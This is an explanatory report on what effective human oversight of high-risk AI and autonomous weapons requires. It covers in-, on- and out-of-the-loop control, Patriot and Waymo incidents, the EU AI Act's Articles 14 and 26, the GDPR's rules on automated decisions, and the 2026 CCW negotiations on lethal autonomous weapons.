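# Human oversight of high-risk AI and autonomous weapons: what effective control requires

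## What human oversight means and why it is required

Human oversight is the work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to prevent or reduce harm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes it as deliberate and explicitly assigned to one or more people, which excludes a bystander who happens to spot a fault. The EU's AI Act makes oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, those whose use can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the Act as requiring that people be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs and override them. In the debate over weapons, the equivalent requirement is "meaningful human control", which means real rather than nominal control over the use of force.

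The work of oversight varies a great deal between settings. A radiologist, for example, examines a mammogram on which software has marked likely abnormalities, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests.

A remote assistant for driverless cars sits in an office, sometimes on another continent, and answers questions that a car's software sends when it cannot resolve a situation. The robotaxi company Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

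The US Army uses Patriot batteries to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In a battery's control station, an officer supervises computers that track and classify whatever the radar detects. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three: the officer, an assistant who shares the supervision, and a communications operator.

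### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system acts only if a person takes part in the decision. For example, a radiologist is in the loop if no recommendation leaves the clinic without her involvement. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop when they neither take part in the decision nor can intervene before the action takes effect.

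The Patriot officer can be in or on the loop, depending on a mode setting. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode Patriot will not fire until the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it.

The remote assistant is harder to classify. For most of a trip, the assistant is out of the loop. In one collision that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and struck a pupil, who reported minor injuries. The remote assistant became involved afterwards, with an emergency call and directions for moving the car to the kerb.

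A remote assistant comes close to being in the loop when the software stops the car and sends a question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Its software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car had stopped correctly, and the agent made the error. The software can reject bad advice, but it did not reject this answer. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

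Outsiders cannot tell how much driverless cars depend on such exchanges. All seven companies that answered US Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The loop terms are not used consistently either. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" only for a person supervising an AI-driven process, and would call the radiologist's arrangement "AI in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", is too vague to mean anything in practice. A buyer or regulator told that a product "keeps a human in the loop" learns more by asking what the system does if that human does nothing.

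### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their account on that kind of counterfactual, replacing the spatial picture with a causal one. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them.

The difference between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto is easy to miss on older scales that rank systems by degree of automation. On a well-known scale from 2000, one level has the computer carry out its suggestion if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. The levels are adjacent, but if the human does not respond, the computer acts only at the second.

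Requiring human approval ensures that a person acts, but not that they use judgment. Someone who clicks "approve" on every output has complete causal power over the system but doesn't exercise it, and Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. On their account, an overseer is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risk substantially. A well-prepared person on the loop may therefore protect people better than a person in the loop who approves outputs perfunctorily.

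Volume is one cause of rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as throughput rises. A clerk who must approve 600 items in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. A colleague who reviewed only the twenty items that looked wrong could spend ten minutes on each, but would miss any errors that looked normal.

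Ignorance of the system is another cause, as Hawley's account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody ordered the launchers to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the missile destroyed the aircraft. The launch required the director's order, but the director either did not know or did not remember what that order would do.

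Letting a system act unless a human stops it is not safer in general than requiring a human to approve each action. If the overseer is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a system that needs approval does not act, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead. Inaction is usually the better failure when the action is a strike on a suspected fighter in a town, but it may be the worse one when a salvo of missiles is incoming. Hawley, though critical of the Patriot missile-defence system, accepts near-autonomous operation against such salvos because operators who had to authorise each shot could not keep up.

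### Autonomous weapons, decision support and functions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States are still negotiating a formal characterization under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve.

*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign group Article 36, quotes a 2011 UK military doctrine note that shows how small the difference can be between a weapon that needs human approval to attack and one that doesn't. The note describes a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. According to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on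 its own sensor data without recourse to a human. The airframe, the search and the recognition software could stay the same, and only the need for human approval would be removed. If the supervisor never refuses, that approval has already lost most of its value, even though a named person still makes the decision.

Autonomy in this sense is a property of individual functions, so a single machine can have a person in the loop for one function and out of it for another. Baum and Laux show this with a car, and Patriot's two modes fit the same scheme.

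| Function | If the person does nothing | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| Car: lane change that needs confirmation | The car stays in its lane | In the loop |
| Car: choice of route | The car follows the route it has computed | On the loop |
| Car: emergency braking | The car brakes before anyone could react | Out of the loop at that moment |
| Patriot: engagement, semi-automatic mode | No launch | In the loop |
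| Patriot: engagement, automatic mode | Launch | On the loop |

Even with emergency braking, a person may keep some influence by adjusting the trigger distance beforehand. Baum and Laux count this as a corrective role.

Automating some of a weapon's functions reduces human control much more than automating others. If a drone navigates by itself but releases weapons only on its crew's command, the crew still decides whether to attack. Automatic identification affects that decision more, because the officer who authorises a shot may be approving a label that the computer has attached to a radar track. Patriot therefore has separate settings for engagement and identification. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Christian Enemark warns against treating "fully autonomous" as the line that matters, because giving AI more functions, though not all of them, might already reduce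 human control to a morally unacceptable level.

### Three reasons for requiring it

The most familiar reason for oversight is that people can catch a machine's errors. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators had to handle those, if they had the time and expertise. People's record at this is mixed. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them did bring gains where the AI had not outperformed the people.

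Someone must also be legally and morally responsible for the outcome. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that AI behaviour must be traceable to human agents, and that accountability breaks down once people give up control completely. In war, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines what is excessive, so Article 36 argues that the rule requires moral judgement by a person who is free to comply or not. The UK doctrine note disagreed, stating that an attack without human authorisation would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles appropriately. The dispute is over whether the law requires a correct result or a human judgement, and better software would resolve it only under the doctrine note's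 reading.

Respect for the people affected is another reason to require human oversight, and it does not depend on error rates. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes life-and-death determinations as "a power previously reserved for humans". Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, said in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that giving this power to a machine crosses "a fundamental moral line". Even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would cross that line. One objection is that civilians under fire benefit more from fewer mistakes than from having a human make the decision. If machines come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers, choosing the most accurate weapon will conflict with this form of respect, which requires a human to decide.

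A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. In the F-18 shootdown, the chain of command failed to catch the error but did provide someone to hold accountable. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and he saw hindsight bias in the board's finding. If he is right, even the accountability was weak, because the blame fell on an officer who had not knowingly ordered a launch.

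### Where the idea came from

Engineers were studying how people supervise machines well before AI oversight became a concern. The concept of supervisory control dates from the 1960s, and Drzymala and colleagues credit the term to Thomas Sheridan. It falls between manual and fully automatic operation: a person monitors an automated process and starts, changes or stops it. Liu and Xu describe how autopilots and fly-by-wire controls moved airline pilots toward this role, from operating the aircraft directly to adjusting its parameters.

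The classic criticism came from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Her *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

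Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use and a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture, but someone monitoring an automated plant has to act on minimal information in an emergency. The task also calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong.

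People also struggle with monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

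Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator has to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better and faster than the operator. No one can verify those decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgement that was considered inadequate for making them. She called this "an impossible task". Her remedies included regular hands-on practice, simulators and automatic shutdown. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

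The half-hour limit applies to people who wait for rare events, like the Patriot crew. Twenty years after Bainbridge's paper, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The limit applies much less to a radiologist who reads one image after another, but both the radiologist and the crew have to check a system that judges better than they do.

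The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate in April 2013, with Article 36's *Killer Robots*. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 answered that a human sets some parameters for any weapon, however autonomous, so the promise excluded nothing until the government said what kind of control it meant. The group proposed three minimum requirements. Those planning and carrying out an attack need adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In Baum and Laux's terms, the positive action is a gate, and the information requirement is meant to keep it from becoming a formality. Article 36 (2015) made the same point, writing that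 control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

By 2014 the phrase had become a central theme of the CCW discussions, but people often left out the original words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that speakers might now mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. The choice has practical consequences. The US has long required "positive human control" of Patriot, but according to Hawley nobody has clearly defined the term, and officials have declared the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

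## Oversight duties for civilian high-risk systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act is more specific than the American requirement of "positive human control" over Patriot. It lists what an overseer must be able to do and divides the work of making that possible between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a program that scores job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the chain's recruiters are the overseers.

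### Which systems the duties cover

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product that must pass an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement. Selecting job applicants is one of the listed purposes.

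The scoring program would stay high-risk even if the supermarket's recruiters checked it carefully and made every final decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on a system's intended purpose. Providers can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting school applications by grade level, but requiring human involvement is not enough to qualify. Software that makes a specific recommendation about a case does not count as "preparatory". Systems that profile people can never use the exemption, and profiling includes predicting how someone will perform at work, so the scoring program cannot qualify.

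Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises the draft differently, saying that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft's general rule is stricter, because the program stays in the high-risk class even when a recruiter has full power to overturn its scores. The quality of human review matters mainly for one exemption, which covers software that compares completed human decisions with earlier ones. The review that follows the comparison must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and consider the evidence behind the original decision. Review by someone who could not change the result would hardly meet that standard.

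The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, while *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reported no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. They will also cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on complying with the requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight.

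The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The supermarket therefore has until December 2027, and a hospital with an AI-based medical device generally has until August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

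Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. An army's decision-support system for choosing targets therefore needs no overseer under EU law. The exclusion depends on the use, so if a police force uses the army's image-recognition software, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

### What the provider must build

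The Omnibus changed the dates of the oversight duty but not its wording. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the scoring program's manual, the provider may tell recruiters to read every application, but it can foresee that busy recruiters will reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications. This plausibly counts as foreseeable misuse, in which case the instruction alone is not enough.

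Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a recruitment program might make it hold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the file, and tell the supermarket using it to have a second recruiter reread a sample of the rejected applications. A program that sends rejections by itself would need stronger measures than one that only flags missing documents.

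Article 14 then lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, the scoring program may score people returning from a career break too low because the provider trained it on the records of full-time staff. Recruiters who don't know this have no reason to look twice at those applications.

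Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Act particularly mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the scoring program. This requirement is modest, since a recruiter can know about automation bias and still follow the score.

The next ability is interpreting the program's output correctly. A score of 60 might mean a 60% chance that the applicant will stay for a year, a rank above 60% of the other applicants, or a degree of resemblance to past hires. A recruiter who mistakes one meaning for another will misjudge people even when the program works correctly.

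Overseers must be free not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter using a program that ranks applicants can do this only for the applications she sees. If 900 people apply and she reads down the ranking until she has filled 50 interviews, the program has in effect rejected most of the others. An override button beside each name would not help them, because she never reaches their names. The provider could instead have the program add some randomly chosen low-scoring applications to the ones she reads.

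Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or similar procedure. For the scoring program, a safe state might mean that rejection emails stop and unprocessed applications wait for a person. If stopping the program discarded those applications, a recruiter who suspected a fault would have a good reason not to stop it.

Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each output, because a person on the loop can have all five abilities without doing so. It does require approval for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two checks are hardly separate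 if the second person sees the first one's verdict before looking at the images.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a passport gate that compares a traveller's face only with the photo in the passport chip falls outside this category, but a gate that also searches a criminal database falls within it. EU or national law may waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so the waiver may remove the Act's strictest form of oversight where people need it most.

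### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The supermarket must use the program according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It may organise its staff as it likes. The article defines none of these four terms, but the hiring case suggests the minimum they must include.

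A competent recruiter can judge an application for a cashier's job without the program's score. Authority means she can reverse a rejection and the reversal takes effect. If the supermarket requires a written justification for each override but none for following the program, and ranks recruiters by how fast they fill vacancies, she has little authority in practice. Support includes time to read the files and someone who can explain an odd score.

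The training duty is separate from the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed from ensuring that staff have sufficient literacy to taking measures that support its development. An introductory course on AI might satisfy the literacy duty, but it would not teach a recruiter where this particular program makes errors.

Other parts of Article 26 impose duties that an inspector can check. Deployers must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The supermarket must also tell applicants that it uses the system on them. If the software records this information, the supermarket's logs could show how often recruiters departed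 from the ranking and how long they kept each file open.

An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, draws on work with deployers of Annex III systems and reports that many of them believe compliance "is the vendor's job". It advises deployers to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 lists acceptable evidence, but their wording supports distinguishing proof that oversight works from proof that someone completed a procedure.

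| Duty | Evidence that would help to meet it | A formality |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and monitor | In a trial, recruiters pick out the kinds of application that the program scores badly | A signed receipt for the manual |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Recruiters' results on applications with deliberately wrong scores | A warning banner on the screen |
| Interpret the output | Recruiters can explain what a score of 60 means | A red or green bar beside each name |
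| Override | Test cases in which recruiters reverse a rejection and the applicant gets an interview | A button that changes the record but not the outcome |
| Stop the system | A drill in which rejection emails stop and applications wait safely | The vendor's telephone number |
| Competence | Sound judgements on applications without scores | A job title |
| Training | Practice on this program's known errors | A certificate from a general AI course |
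| Authority | Recruiters can reverse a rejection without a manager's consent | A policy that names a "responsible person" |
| Support | Rosters that allow time for reading | An email address that nobody monitors |

### When a score counts as the decision

The hiring program also comes under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

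Human involvement therefore has a legal effect under the GDPR that it lacks in the AI Act's classification rules. If a recruiter really decides, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. This gives companies a reason to put a nominal reviewer between the software and the applicant. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidelines on automated decisions. The guidelines require meaningful oversight, not a "token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

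The Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender made the decision.

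On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would owe people an explanation without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency that calculated it would have no duty to tell them.

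The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to hiring. If the software firm calculates the scores and the supermarket almost never interviews anyone below 60, the firm's score may count as the decision, even though a recruiter clicks "reject". The Court set no numerical threshold for "strongly", so the answer depends on how recruiters use the scores. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning oversight take cues from the GDPR. Following SCHUFA, they could check how often the final decision differs from the score.

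### Effectiveness without a measure

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it demands effective oversight without saying how to measure it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that the Act requires overseers to be capable, but regulators can observe only whether a company followed procedure by assigning and training someone. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Regulators would not have found this problem by checking records of the clinicians' qualifications and training.

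The experiment also shows that researchers can measure the problem, which weakens Bauer's claim that regulators cannot verify the capability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. The Act does not specify which test a provider must use, and checklists require far fewer resources than experiments.

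In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 obligations and had four raters with AI backgrounds classify them. Most concerned processes or documentation, and only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI. A company could therefore put a lot of effort into compliance but little into checking whether its overseers catch errors.

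Defenders of the Act's approach can argue that a functional standard, which states what people must be able to do, suits systems as different as exam software and emergency dispatch. A minimum reading time might improve hiring but would be dangerous when an ambulance is waiting. A quota for overrides would be worse, because if a program is wrong in 1% of cases and the law required recruiters to overturn 5% of its outputs, they would have to overturn at least four correct outputs for every wrong one. These are good reasons not to write one number into the Act, but they do not rule out requiring each provider to choose a measure for its own system, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch, and to set a pass mark before testing.

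South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, is even less specific. It requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to arrange for human management and supervision, but it has no list of abilities like the one in Article 14 and leaves the details to the science ministry.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The delay is one of the reasons given in the Omnibus for amending the Act.

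The EU published the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, so following it creates no presumption that a system meets Article 14. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Until it is final, providers that want official help can use a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI agency, AESIA.

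Outsiders have had difficulty following how the EU's AI standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency from the organisations that write them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These organisations' decisions may determine whether a provider has to test its overseers or only document that it has some.

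## What international law and governments require of autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes military systems, so the duties of a soldier who switches on an autonomous weapon come mainly from international humanitarian law (IHL), which binds the parties to an armed conflict whatever technology they use. Governments add their own policies. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though in September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a detailed but non-binding text.

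### Three rules and an unknown target

Suppose an officer launches a weapon that will circle over a valley for two hours, search for armoured vehicles and strike any it finds. She knows the kind of target, but not which vehicle the weapon will hit, or where. She must still comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules most fully. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined that treaty, but customary law still binds them to the basic rules, though states disagree about some of the details.

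Distinction means she may attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Since she cannot check each vehicle, she needs good grounds to believe that anything matching the weapon's target description in that valley during those two hours will be a military objective. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a lorry or a farmhouse becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, and the use may end before the weapon arrives. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore told the CCW experts on 1 September 2026 that it wants to confine autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. People are harder to classify than tanks because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection at once, and a sensor may not detect the change.

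Proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm, requires weighing the civilian harm expected from an attack against the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The officer must estimate both without knowing which vehicle the weapon will find. Suppose the weapon is equally likely to find one in any of ten places. Nine have no civilians, but a strike at the tenth, beside a market, would probably kill twenty. The average is two deaths per strike, which she might consider acceptable for destroying a tank, but the strike beside the market could still be excessive. Excluding the market from the search area would protect civilians better than relying on the average.

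The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An officer firing an ordinary missile can verify the target shortly beforehand, but in the valley she has to verify the whole area in advance, and her information becomes outdated as the weapon circles. If refugees enter the valley after ninety minutes, her original judgement no longer reflects the situation. Norway told the experts that a determination before activation can be enough, but not always, because constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change.

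None of these rules requires certainty. Singapore reminded the group that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Ukraine pointed to the "reasonable military commander" test, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied to decisions about anticipated effects.

The ICRC reads IHL as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this reading, they do not necessarily need direct control over the weapon itself. An officer who has no idea how the weapon will behave in the valley cannot apply any of the three rules to it.

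### The text of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had worked since 2024 on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version dated 18 December 2025. Much of the wording changed in the final week before the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

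| Point | December 2025 | September 2026 | Who wanted a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the system | A "functionally integrated combination" | A combination "operating together" | The Chair, to avoid terms that delegations read differently |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Israel, the UK and others |
| Law to comply with | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict | The United States, with British and Canadian support |
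| Making and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Removed | Delegations that the Chair did not name |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission parameters | None of significance without human intervention | Missing or unfinished, according to France | The United States, China and Israel |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" | Missing or inadequate, according to Panama | Israel |

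Paragraph 25 of the adopted report contains the characterization that the group had been unable to reach for years. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes it in full. The characterization covers any weapon, or group of weapons, and the technology "operating together" with it, if the whole can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

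Sari argues that the old phrase "functionally integrated" covered only components that the weapon needed to work. It would not have covered a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may validate it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, all of these may count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and states may have to include them in the legal review of new weapons. The Chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the wider wording is better for oversight, because the software that labels a target may run far from the launcher.

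Shortly before adoption, the Chair put some shared understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. One was that whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a Patriot battery appears to qualify even while its crew keeps it in semi-automatic mode, since it could also fire without their approval.

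The Chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". The officer in the valley has chosen a category, armoured vehicles, and the weapon selects which of them to attack, so it is autonomous. If she had identified a particular column of tanks and the weapon only distributed its shots among them, she would have chosen the group herself, and the weapon would apparently fall outside the characterization. Decision-support systems also fall outside it when a person really decides on each attack, but the IHL rules still apply to those attacks.

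The December text banned the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also banned using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. These bans mostly restate existing law. After the adoption, France told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference that the final report combined "clear prohibitions" with regulation of other systems, according to the United Nations transcript.

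The Chair removed the paragraph banning the making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring of unlawful systems, and left the matter to future negotiations. In a United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Another United Nations transcript shows that Australia, which opposed much of the stricter wording elsewhere, had been willing to accept the paragraph if later talks settled the exceptions. The remaining text rules out using a weapon that can never comply with IHL, but not building or selling one.

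States also argued about the practical measures for control, such as limits on targets, duration and area. The December text introduced them with "States should ensure". Israel wanted measures that states "can include, where appropriate", and Australia refused any wording that would require all of them in every situation. Pakistan replied that states should not pick among the measures. The ICRC thought the measures were already too general to weaken further, since they set no maximum area or duration.

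The December text limited the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself, a limit that applies directly to the valley example. The Chair's draft of 1 September removed it. Denmark welcomed the cut. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the Chair to restore the limit, and Norway explained that making a weapon stop for renewed authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep it in line with the commander's intent.

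### "Meaningful", "judgement" and "control"

Many states entered the talks wanting the phrase "meaningful human control". Belgium told the group on 1 September that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise, but the United States would not accept that either. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which follows the meetings, records the US objections in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The US said that human control was a new term, that IHL did not require it, and that states did not agree on what it meant. In March 2026, the US delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

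As a compromise, the Chair proposed reversing the order, to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase implied that somebody must control the weapon continuously, whereas people can also exercise judgement when they design it, plan the mission or decide to activate it. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. It saw the human judgement that the law requires as the indispensable part, and measures of control as the means of putting that judgement into effect.

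Pakistan was concerned that if "human" describes only the judgement, a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. Sri Lanka feared that putting control first would reduce the human role to technical administration and make it harder to convict a commander, because war crimes require intent and knowledge. The adopted text partly addresses Pakistan's concern. Italy, summarising it afterwards, described control as exercised "directly or indirectly", and the draft of 1 September had made clear that human beings exercise it.

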